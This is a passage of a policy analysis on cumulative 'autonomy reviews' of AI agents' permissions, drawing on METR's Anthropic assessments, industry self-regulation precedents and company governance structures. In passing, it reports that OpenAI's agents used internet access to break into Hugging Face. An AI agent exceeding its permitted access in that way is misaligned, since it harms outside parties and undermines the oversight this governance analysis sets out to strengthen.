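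Outside reviewers can get a company to correct its account. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. When METR published the review in May, it expected Anthropic to update the public report along the lines they had discussed.

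### METR's November assessment

METR saw far more when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, work that Globaia dates to between August and October. It interviewed staff and received data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing power, along with benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. The scores for unreleased models refute the argument that there had been one sudden jump and no lasting change in the rate of progress, which Mowshowitz points out someone could make by looking only at public models.

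According to Globaia, METR's best guess for October was that AI accounted for about 80% of the rough doubling in Anthropic's pace, mainly by helping researchers rather than working alone. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation.

Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

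Readers could therefore see the conclusions and some of the data behind the doubling, but had to take much of the rest on trust. Cotra notes that the redactions included METR's reasons for thinking that AI was the main cause, and Mowshowitz adds that they included its analysis of what might slow progress. Cotra works at METR but wasn't part of the project, so she too had to rely on the public version. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting any report, but thinks Congress should obtain the full text, by subpoena if necessary.

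The redactions also make it harder to tell whether Anthropic has reached the threshold at which some of its promises about rivals apply, and three assessments of this differ. Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the condition that AI has dramatically accelerated progress. METR, in a separate review, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra concluded from the public material that Anthropic had crossed it by November.

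### What a rival could learn

An autonomy review should need fewer redactions than METR's assessment did, because a list of permissions reveals little about how a developer makes better models. The list could still help attackers by showing which agents act without supervision, so an evaluator could read it in full but publish only the baseline date, the number of permissions, the total, and whether the developer had stayed within its cap. The evaluator should also have the right, as METR did, to say when the developer had removed something that affected the findings.

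Rivals could compare these results only if evaluators used the same method at every company. METR did something similar in a pilot study, the *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. An evaluator with comparable access to all four, counting permissions in the same unit, could tell each company whether the other three had kept to a cap. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors requires strong evidence about what they are doing, and it is hard to see where else that evidence would come from.

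## Whether voluntary programmes hold without penalties

Even if evaluators could tell every developer which of its rivals had kept to an autonomy cap, somebody would still have to deal with those that hadn't. Supporters of voluntary programmes expect reputation and peer pressure to be enough, while critics think companies will cheat unless they face penalties. No industry has tried voluntary autonomy reviews, but there is evidence from AI companies' earlier pledges and from the chemical and nuclear industries, which have policed themselves for decades. Governments also impose reviews of accumulated change on nuclear plants and aircraft.

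These arrangements differ most in what anyone can stop when a company falls short:

| Arrangement | Who pays for the checks | Who decides | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pledges of 2023 and 2024 | Each company, if it checks at all | The company | Whatever the company chooses |
| Responsible Care (chemicals) | Member companies | The members themselves, with outside auditors from 2005 | Membership, in theory |
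| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (US) | Utilities, by number of reactors | The institute's inspectors, with a federal regulator behind them | A plant's operation, and perhaps its insurance |
| Ten-yearly safety review (French reactors) | The operator, EDF | The nuclear regulator | A reactor's operation |
| Changed product rule (US aircraft) | The manufacturer | The aviation regulator | Approval of the new version |

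### What AI companies did with earlier pledges

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, share information about risks and protect model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for each company from what it had published by the end of 2024.

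OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%, although another summary by Wang and colleagues gives 52%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about its security. Some signatories hardly develop models. But the White House created no way to monitor the commitments, so outsiders can't tell whether a company kept its work private or did nothing. The scores also don't show whether the pledge changed anyone's behaviour, since a company could earn points for what it would have done anyway.

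At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, which is closer to a review. Sixteen signed at first. In February 2025 the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had missed at least one part of the promise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that by the end of the year 12 companies had published frameworks and six others still had not.

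Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria that they took from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best framework on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low marks do not simply reflect an impossible standard. (SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company, to write the framework that came third.)

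Some of the weakest items matter a great deal for autonomy reviews:

- Seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on how often they would re-evaluate their models. Anthropic earned full marks by naming both a time interval and an increase in computing power.
- The median score was 6% for processes to show that a model won't escape control.
- All 12 scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

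These scores measure what companies wrote, which companies can easily rewrite. xAI, for example, set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities in a draft framework, then removed them from the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. A developer could likewise promise a numerical cap on autonomy, then delete it once its agents were about to exceed it.

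Anthropic's score is also out of date. Stelling and colleagues assessed its May 2025 policy and credited it with a commitment to pause training. Anthropic has since dropped that commitment and added Risk Reports, so a new score could be higher or lower.

California's fines for breaking a framework may not help much, because what counts as a violation is still legally unclear, and a developer that promises only that it "may consider" pausing can hardly break that promise. The White House Accord of 2026 improves on the 2023 commitments by calling for outside auditors, but it also has no penalty.

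### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes containing more than 100 practices, and required all its members to adopt them. Members had to set goals for reducing pollution, but they chose the goals themselves, so a company could meet that requirement by using less office paper.

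Members also assessed their own progress. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this worked by comparing members with other US chemical companies, using toxic emissions figures that companies had to report by law. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

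In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so it is safer to conclude only that members improved no faster. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but after 1990 non-members sped up while members continued at roughly their old rate.

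King and Lenox also found that companies with high emissions for their sector were more likely to join. They suspect that membership made careless companies look careful. A more innocent explanation may be that members reported their emissions more honestly, or that the programme drew attention to companies that stayed out.

A related study, Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, partly supports the suspicion. It found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry had formed its own regulatory body. Companies apparently gained some protection from one another's accidents even though members weren't cleaning up any faster. If AI developers all announced autonomy reviews, they might get the same benefit before any of them had withdrawn a permission.

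Responsible Care did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. A different statistical method put the reduction at 0.66 accidents, or about 15% of the same starting rate. Even on that estimate, the programme saved $180 million a year.

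Companies may have worked harder on accidents than on pollution because an explosion damages their own plant, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If AI developers behave similarly, a programme without penalties could lead them to withdraw permissions that endanger their own systems. It would probably do less about permissions whose misuse would mainly hurt outsiders, such as the internet access that OpenAI's agents used to attack Hugging Face.

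### What outside certification changed

The chemical association later tried to make Responsible Care stricter by requiring outside certification from 2005 (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). Accredited auditors visited each company's headquarters and some of its facilities. Every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificates every three years after that.

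Two studies compared members with other chemical companies before and after the change. In their published 2019 study, the same economists examined emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same period. Neither result rules out a small improvement, but critics who blamed the programme's failures on self-assessment would have expected a larger one.

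The most likely reason is the auditors' criteria. Vidovic and colleagues explain that a company had to show that it had a system for setting and reviewing its goals, but did not have to reach any particular level of emissions. Illinois's audits, which check AI developers against their own frameworks, will have a similar weakness. An audit of autonomy would need to cover the total itself, for example by testing whether the developer's agents could exceed 5 points.

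Like the chemical companies of 1990, AI developers know far more about their own operations than outsiders do, suffer when a competitor causes a scandal, and face antitrust risk if they punish one another. There are far fewer leading AI developers, which should make a free rider easier to spot. But they have no public inventory of permissions comparable to the emissions figures King and Lenox used, so nobody could repeat the study on a voluntary programme of autonomy reviews.

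### Why peer review held in the nuclear industry

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the best evidence that companies can police one another. US utilities founded it in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied it in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years.

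An inspection takes five or six weeks, two of them at the plant. A team of about 20, some of them borrowed from other utilities, writes a report rather than filling in a checklist. INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5, which triggers a shutdown. Once a year its president reads all the grades to the utilities' chief executives in a private room. Any executive whose plant received a 4 must explain it on the spot.

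The chief executives listen because each of them could suffer from another's accident. Insurance gives them a more direct reason, because the utilities insure their plants through a company they own together, which charges less for sites with good grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and the insurer's board would quickly discuss ending its cover. No utility has ever left. Membership is also fairly cheap, since INPO's 2010 budget of $99 million came to a little under $1 million per reactor.

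Besides inspecting plants, INPO continuously collects data so that a utility can compare its reactors with one another and with the rest of the industry, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). A developer could make similar comparisons if an outside body collected every company's AI permissions in a common unit.

People disagree about how much INPO depends on penalties. Claims Journal (2010) credited the chief executives' involvement and the tough but private reviews rather than federal authority or fines. It noted that reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by the late 2000s, though INPO was not the only cause. King and Lenox put more weight on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that can close a plant.

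The case that made INPO's name suggests that its peer pressure needed the NRC behind it. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO arranged more inspections and sent letters, but the plant shut down only when the NRC ordered it to. After the shutdown, the utility proposed a plan for reopening, and an industry panel convened by INPO criticised it so severely that several top executives eventually lost their jobs.

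*The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, the Tuck School of Business's summary of King's research, takes a similar view of self-regulation in general. It says effective programmes have clear, impartial checks and discipline their members through outside groups or the threat of government action.

The Union of Concerned Scientists has accused INPO of inspecting some plants without enough rigour and has asked whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it. INPO also keeps its grades from the public, which may encourage frankness but leaves outsiders dependent on the regulator for information.

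### Could AI developers build an INPO?

AI development has some of the conditions that helped INPO. A handful of companies lead the field, and they employ many of the people who understand it best. A catastrophe caused by one company's agents could also lead to harsh rules for all of them. So far, though, developers share less of the damage than the utilities did. For example, California sued only OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in.

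Competition is a larger difference. Utilities faced relatively little competition because governments regulated their markets, so a utility could lend its best engineers to a struggling plant without helping a rival take its customers. AI developers compete for both customers and staff. The oil spill commission worried that oil companies would not want inspectors from rival firms to see their trade secrets, and that joint safety work might lead to antitrust claims. Both worries apply at least as strongly to AI, which is a reason to use independent evaluators for autonomy reviews.

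Developers also have no regulator that can close them down for a bad grade and no insurer that would make cover depend on the grade. An insurer could fill part of this gap by requiring a yearly cumulative review. In the assurance game described earlier, this requirement would lower a developer's payoff from skipping reviews while a rival held them. But a developer rich enough to pay for ordinary accidents itself could do without the insurance.

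Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear startups are reluctant to join even INPO. Only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors belongs to INPO's scheme for suppliers. A former NRC official explained that new companies question any cost that doesn't help their profits, and that they haven't yet seen how INPO's advice prevents expensive shutdowns. An adviser to one startup said it was too early to commit before the NRC had decided how it would oversee small reactors. AI startups could make the same objections to a programme designed by the largest developers.

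The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is reducing its own inspections, which its chair has justified by citing the industry's strong safety culture. The Center on Global Energy Policy warned in February that recent developments had challenged the agency's independence. If the authority of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, rests partly on the NRC, the government could weaken both by relying on INPO to do more. Legislators could make the same mistake with AI if they treated a working voluntary programme as a reason not to regulate.

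### The ten-yearly review of French reactors

France makes reviews of ageing reactors compulsory. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a French reactor's authorisation has no end date, but a review every ten years sets the conditions for the next ten. The French nuclear regulator, ASNR (2025), says the review covers the plant's condition, what operators have learned from running it, new scientific knowledge and the rules for similar plants.

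The latest round covers 20 reactors that are approaching 40 years of operation. EDF, the state-owned company that runs them, carried out the first studies, and the regulator analysed these from 2021 to 2024 with advice from outside experts. In July 2025, after consulting the public, the regulator, ASNR, set out what EDF must do to keep the reactors running and required it to report its progress every year.

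Engineers designed some equipment in France's 1300 MW reactors on the assumption that it would operate for 40 years, so EDF must now update the design studies or replace the equipment, World Nuclear News' *French regulator says 1300 MW units can operate beyond 40 years* reports. A developer could likewise record the assumptions behind each permission and review the permission when one of them expires. The French regulator, ASNR, also requires improvements that bring old reactors closer to the safety of the newest, "third-generation" designs. A similar requirement would suit autonomy reviews, because re-baselining doesn't by itself raise the standard that a system must meet.

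EDF pays for the work, which it expects to cost about €6 billion, according to Reuters' *EDF to Spend Estimated $7 Billion on Extending Life of Nuclear Plants* (2025). That averages €300 million per reactor. The regulator can demand this because EDF needs its consent to run the reactors and can't move them to another country.

AI developers have neither constraint, and they work much faster. At Anthropic's recent pace, a developer would release about 17 generations of its best model during a four-year analysis. But a developer can withdraw a permission without rebuilding anything. A legislature could copy the principle that permission to continue depends on passing the review, but the review cycle would have to be months long.

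### The changed product rule and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft manufacturers often update an old design in stages. If regulators judged each version only against the one before, a manufacturer could keep an aircraft under decades-old safety rules through a series of small changes. To address this, the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) changed product rule normally requires a manufacturer that wants to change a certified design to meet the rules in force when it applies. The manufacturer can keep older rules if the change isn't significant, or where the newer ones would be impractical or add little to safety.

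The rule contains a form of cumulative review. To decide whether a change is significant, the FAA must consider it together with all earlier relevant changes to the design.

This did not prevent the failure of the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX 50 years later as a new version of it. Boeing had to meet current rules for much of what it changed, but the FAA let it keep older standards for some systems, including parts of the cockpit warning system. Airlines would save on training if their pilots could move easily from earlier 737s, so Boeing had a commercial reason to present the differences as small.

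The MAX's larger engines altered its handling, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees, but still let the software act on readings from a single sensor. False readings activated MCAS before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

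Raising that limit was much like an autonomy increment. Boeing kept the software's name and purpose but gave it much more power to act without a pilot's approval. Boeing later admitted that two of its employees had deceived the FAA's pilot-training officials about the change. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's staff. It could refuse approval, but some of its officials didn't know what they needed to examine.

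AI developers also build on earlier systems, race their competitors and know more about their own products than any government does. Unlike Boeing, they need no certificate before they expand what their agents may do, so a regulator would have even less chance to notice a similar change. A list of permissions wouldn't reveal the change if the entry still read "adjust the tail". Reviewers would need to record each permission's limits as well as its name, and someone independent would have to test whether the agents stayed within those limits.

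## Who inside a company would own and enforce the reviews

Boeing's own staff did much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and a developer that reviews its own agents' permissions will have a similar conflict of interest. Even if a law or an agreement requires the review, the developer's employees will have to keep the record of autonomy increments, run the review, decide what to do about the findings, withdraw any permission that should end, and check that all of this happened. Some of those employees will have targets that depend on the agents doing more.

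### Why a product team shouldn't hold all five jobs

The team that builds a coding agent knows best what the agent can do, so it should enter each new permission in the record. But it is poorly placed to judge the total, even if everyone on it is honest. The team has a release date to meet, and it has already decided that each permission was worth granting. It may not know what other teams have allowed their agents to do. If it also did the checking, it would probably miss any permission it had left off the record.

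Many companies divide responsibility for managing risk according to the "three lines of defence" model. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies this model to AI developers. Operating teams build the product and manage its risks. A risk function supports, monitors and challenges those teams. Internal audit, a unit independent of management, assesses the work of both and reports to the board. The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% reported that their organisation followed it. In 2022 Schuett found no sign that the big technology companies or AI labs followed it, though the big technology companies had internal audit departments.

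Schuett suggests that research leads or product managers handle risks day to day under a single senior executive, because sharing final responsibility tends to dilute it. A chief risk officer would answer for the risk management process, with help from legal and compliance staff. Schuett would generally not give this role to technical safety or policy teams, which rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management. A smaller lab without internal auditors would have to assign at least one person to internal auditing.

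He doesn't discuss permissions for agents, but the five jobs could fit his model like this:

| Job | Who could do it | What might go wrong if the product team did it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the record | Product teams make the entries; the risk function holds the master copy | One vague entry covers dozens of permissions |
| Run the review | Risk function | The team scores its own permissions low |
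| Decide | An executive who doesn't run the product, or the board if the total would exceed the cap | The release date settles the question |
| Withdraw a permission | Security staff, using access that expires automatically | The permission lapses on paper but still works |
| Check | Internal audit | Nobody tests whether the agent has lost its access |

There is little evidence for the model, and Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units without an audit. Critics say that risk staff are often too close to the people who earn the profits, lack the expertise to challenge them, and see only what those people choose to show them. Schuett (2023) adds in *Frontier AI developers need an internal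 audit function* that internal audit slows work down and that senior managers can capture it.

Another common criticism is that when several people share responsibility, none of them takes it. Separate approvals already have this problem, and three groups reviewing the total autonomy could have it too. A company could reduce the risk by making one named person accountable for the total.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance. An autonomy review would draw mostly on the last two, because permissions are a form of access control and somebody has to approve them. Gomez and colleagues expect system and governance audits to cost less and disrupt releases less than model audits, and their findings to stay valid for longer. That last advantage may not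 hold for a company that grants new permissions every month.

### The bodies that exist now

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is responsible for implementing the RSP. Under version 3.4, the RSO can approve relevant training and deployment decisions, review major contracts, allocate resources and interpret the policy. Internal experts draft each Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the RSO then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company should do next. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company.

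The decision goes above the chief executive in one case, when an argument from marginal risk plays a major role in deciding to go ahead. The board and the trust must then both approve the Risk Report. The trust can also request an outside review of any report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

The RSO's position doesn't fit the three lines very well, because the same person approves decisions, interprets the rules and receives reports of violations. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, so a leader of its research also had to judge the risks of that research. A co-founder has authority that an ordinary risk officer might lack, but is less independent of the work. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to review whether it followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.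 Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff from across the company, judges whether safeguards are sufficient. It can recommend deployment, more tests or stronger safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees major model releases and, according to OpenAI (2025), can delay one until safety concerns are resolved. This gives a body above the chief executive a standing power to delay releases, whereas Anthropic's policy requires the board's consent only in the case of marginal risk. Any board can overrule its chief executive, but a committee assigned to oversee releases is more likely to be paying attention.

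OpenAI's arrangements may change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was revising the framework that sets them out. Who does the work is also disputed. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, while OpenAI says the team remains.

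Google divides its approvals by type of launch. Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases, and separate reviews for the many applications built on those models. An AGI Futures Council complements these reviews. It includes senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves the decision to accept a serious risk to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

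None of these bodies has the task of reviewing accumulated permissions. The table shows which ones come closest.

| Job | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the record | Experts who draft Risk Reports | Staff who document the advisory group's decisions | Not named |
| Run the review | The same experts | Safety Advisory Group | Safety, legal and compliance reviewers |
| Decide | Chief executive and RSO; board and trust if marginal risk is central | Leadership | Launch Review forum for models; an unnamed body for serious risks |
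| Withdraw a permission | Chief executive and RSO | Leadership; the board committee can delay a release | Not named |
| Check | Yearly outside review of procedures | Board committee | Yearly assessment of its own adherence |

The internal checking team and independent board committee called for in the White House Accord could take on some of these jobs. The technical means to withdraw permissions also exist. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was tightening permissions across its research systems after the Hugging Face break-in. In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, according to its *Safety* news page.

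### One permission comes up for renewal

Suppose a developer has granted six permissions worth 0.8 points each, for a total of 4.8 under a cap of 5. One, which lets a coding agent merge its own changes, expires on Friday. On Tuesday a rival ships the same feature. The head of the product wants the permission renewed before customers notice any difference.

Risk staff originally scored the permission at 0.8 because a person set every task. Other agents can now set tasks too, so the staff raise the score to 1.2, which would bring the total to 5.2. The product head thinks 0.9 is fairer. That would make the total 4.9, just within the cap.

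The three companies' published policies include neither the cap nor the expiry date, but their current rules suggest who would settle the argument. At Anthropic, the RSO would first have to decide whether the RSP covers the renewal, because the company would be continuing an existing permission, not deploying a new model. If the RSO decided it didn't, the product head might be able to renew the permission without further review. Otherwise, the RSO and the chief executive would decide whether to renew it, and the board and the trust would probably learn of the decision afterwards.

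The product head might argue that the rival's launch will draw customers away, which is a commercial reason and doesn't trigger any special procedure. Or they might argue that renewal adds little danger because the rival's agent already creates it. That is an argument from marginal risk, and the board and the trust would have to approve a Risk Report that relied heavily on it. The product head would therefore have a reason to prefer the commercial argument, although a single permission would rarely matter enough to a whole Risk Report to require that approval.

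At OpenAI, the dispute would begin over whether the renewal is a significant change in how the company deploys the model. The product head could say nothing is changing. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies. If the model's capabilities had crossed one of OpenAI's thresholds, the group would also consider the risk from comparable models at other companies, so the rival's launch could influence the safety assessment. The group tries to recommend actions that disrupt as little as possible, and might suggest requiring human approval for only the most sensitive merges. Leadership would then weigh that advice against the product head's warning about lost customers. The board committee's power to delay releases might not help, because this feature has been out for months.

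At Google, who owns the review would depend partly on who uses the agent. If customers use it, the renewal would probably go through an application review. If Google's own researchers use it to automate their work, the framework could treat it as a high-risk internal deployment. If the model had also reached one of the relevant capability levels, the unnamed governance function would have to find the remaining risk acceptable. The product head would therefore have a reason to present the agent as an ordinary application. The rival's launch should matter less for internal use, because Google lists other companies' models as a consideration for misuse but not for the risk that its own models act against its intentions.

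In all three companies, the product head can apply pressure before anyone discusses the score, by arguing that the renewal doesn't need a review. A developer could prevent this by adopting a few rules before the first permission expires:

- Access ends on the expiry date unless someone renews it, and the system removes it automatically.
- Risk staff set the score. The product head can object in writing but can't change it.
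- An executive who doesn't run the product decides on renewals within the cap, and a board committee decides on anything above it.
- The chief executive can extend a permission once, for at most 14 days, and must tell the board why.

Under these rules, the product head could ask the board committee for an exception, give up another permission, or accept that the agent must ask before merging. A better option would be for the developer to renew the permission only for tasks a person has set. This would restore the assumption behind the original score, so the total would return to 4.8 and most customers would keep the feature.

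OpenAI has proposed a similar default for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The people who want to continue would have to justify doing so, as a product head would under a sunset.

### Whether such bodies hold under pressure

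An early test of GPT-4 shows how a company can bypass a safety board. OpenAI and its investor Microsoft had set up a joint board to review major models before release. In June 2024 the New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested the model in India in late 2022 without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but later acknowledged running small tests with an early version that the board had not reviewed beforehand.

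The board could withhold its approval, but Microsoft evidently didn't need it to start the test. A committee on autonomy would have the same weakness if product teams could turn on an agent's permissions themselves. The developer could instead build its systems so that an agent gets access only after the committee records its approval.

Companies also break their own rules through carelessness. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP, it found several lapses besides the late tests. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and tests in one field weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it deserves credit for publishing them. But it concluded that it needed a better way to track compliance. A register of several hundred permissions would be harder to keep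 up than that first policy.

In the autumn of 2026, two resignations raised doubts about whether safety staff could influence their companies. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but considered current models low-risk. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. According to Digital Market Reports, he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

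Robinson's departure is the more relevant of the two because his work was close to running a review. Neither resignation shows that managers overruled a particular safety decision, and people who leave may be unusually pessimistic. Still, reviewers who resign can no longer object to the next permission. A board could ask departing reviewers, without managers present, whether anyone had pressed them to change a finding.

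### Reporting channels for staff

An engineer may notice that an agent is still using an expired permission long before an auditor does. Anthropic lists three channels for safety concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggestions, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of the RSP. Staff can choose who receives a report about the RSP, and the options include at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. A report about the RSO must go to at least one board member. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports about the RSP, including those the company couldn't substantiate. Anthropic also promises to protect people who make reports from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns.

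In February Anthropic added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might violate the policy. This could be especially useful for small permissions, because an engineer who isn't sure whether a change needs approval may not want to accuse anyone.

OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about possible violations of its framework. Employees can request a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. They may also be able to raise concerns with the company's outside evaluators, since OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists discussions with employees among its procedures.

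These channels work only if staff know what the company has decided. In July Anthropic stopped promising to share completely unredacted Risk Reports with all regular staff, and now promises them to at least 200 employees. Everyone else with regular clearance receives a version with minimal redactions. A register of permissions would need wider access than the unredacted reports, because the person who notices a discrepancy could be on any team that works with the agents. The company must also have a rule requiring a review before renewal. Without one, an employee who reports a hasty renewal can report only a disagreement, not a violation.

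### What a law could add

A developer can't abolish a post that the law requires, though it can redesign its own committees whenever it likes. One precedent is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after Enron collapsed, which requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' financial reports personally. An officer who had to sign the yearly autonomy review would have a similar personal reason to ask whether the list was complete, and could tell an impatient product head that the law required the review.

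Existing AI rules mostly assign responsibility to companies and boards. Gomez and colleagues explain that signatories of the EU code must decide who assesses their risk management and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes one of its companies responsible for complying with California's law and another, OpenAI Ireland, responsible for the EU code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes, which is a very different task from deciding what a research agent in California may do.

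The framework also shows why it helps to make one person responsible for a judgement. OpenAI checks every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models, but doesn't consider an update necessary if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed. The EU code's exception also requires the model's tools and human oversight to be unchanged. OpenAI promises an update if new uses or integrations materially undermine the case for a model's safety, so somebody must judge when accumulated permissions have reached that point, but the framework doesn't say who.

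Legislators could address this by adding a sentence to the amendment proposed earlier for Illinois, requiring a senior officer with no responsibility for product revenue to sign the yearly summary. In California, an officer named as owner of the autonomy review would also have a strong claim to SB 53's whistleblower protections, which cover employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

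Giving an officer a title without power could make matters worse, because the chief executive might appoint someone junior, ignore their advice and blame them after an accident. An officer who feared personal liability might also refuse harmless permissions. The law would therefore have to give the officer access to the full register, the power to suspend a permission until the board meets, and a direct line to the directors. It could also require the board's consent to dismiss the officer.

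A legally required auditor has a different advantage, because the product head can't influence the auditor's career. But Schuett points out that outside auditors may lack context and usually see a company at only one moment. In the renewal case, an auditor who visited in December would be too late to affect Friday's decision, though the product head would know someone would read the file.

Legal duties would also weaken the product head's best argument, because the rival would need its own officer to sign off on the same kind of permission.
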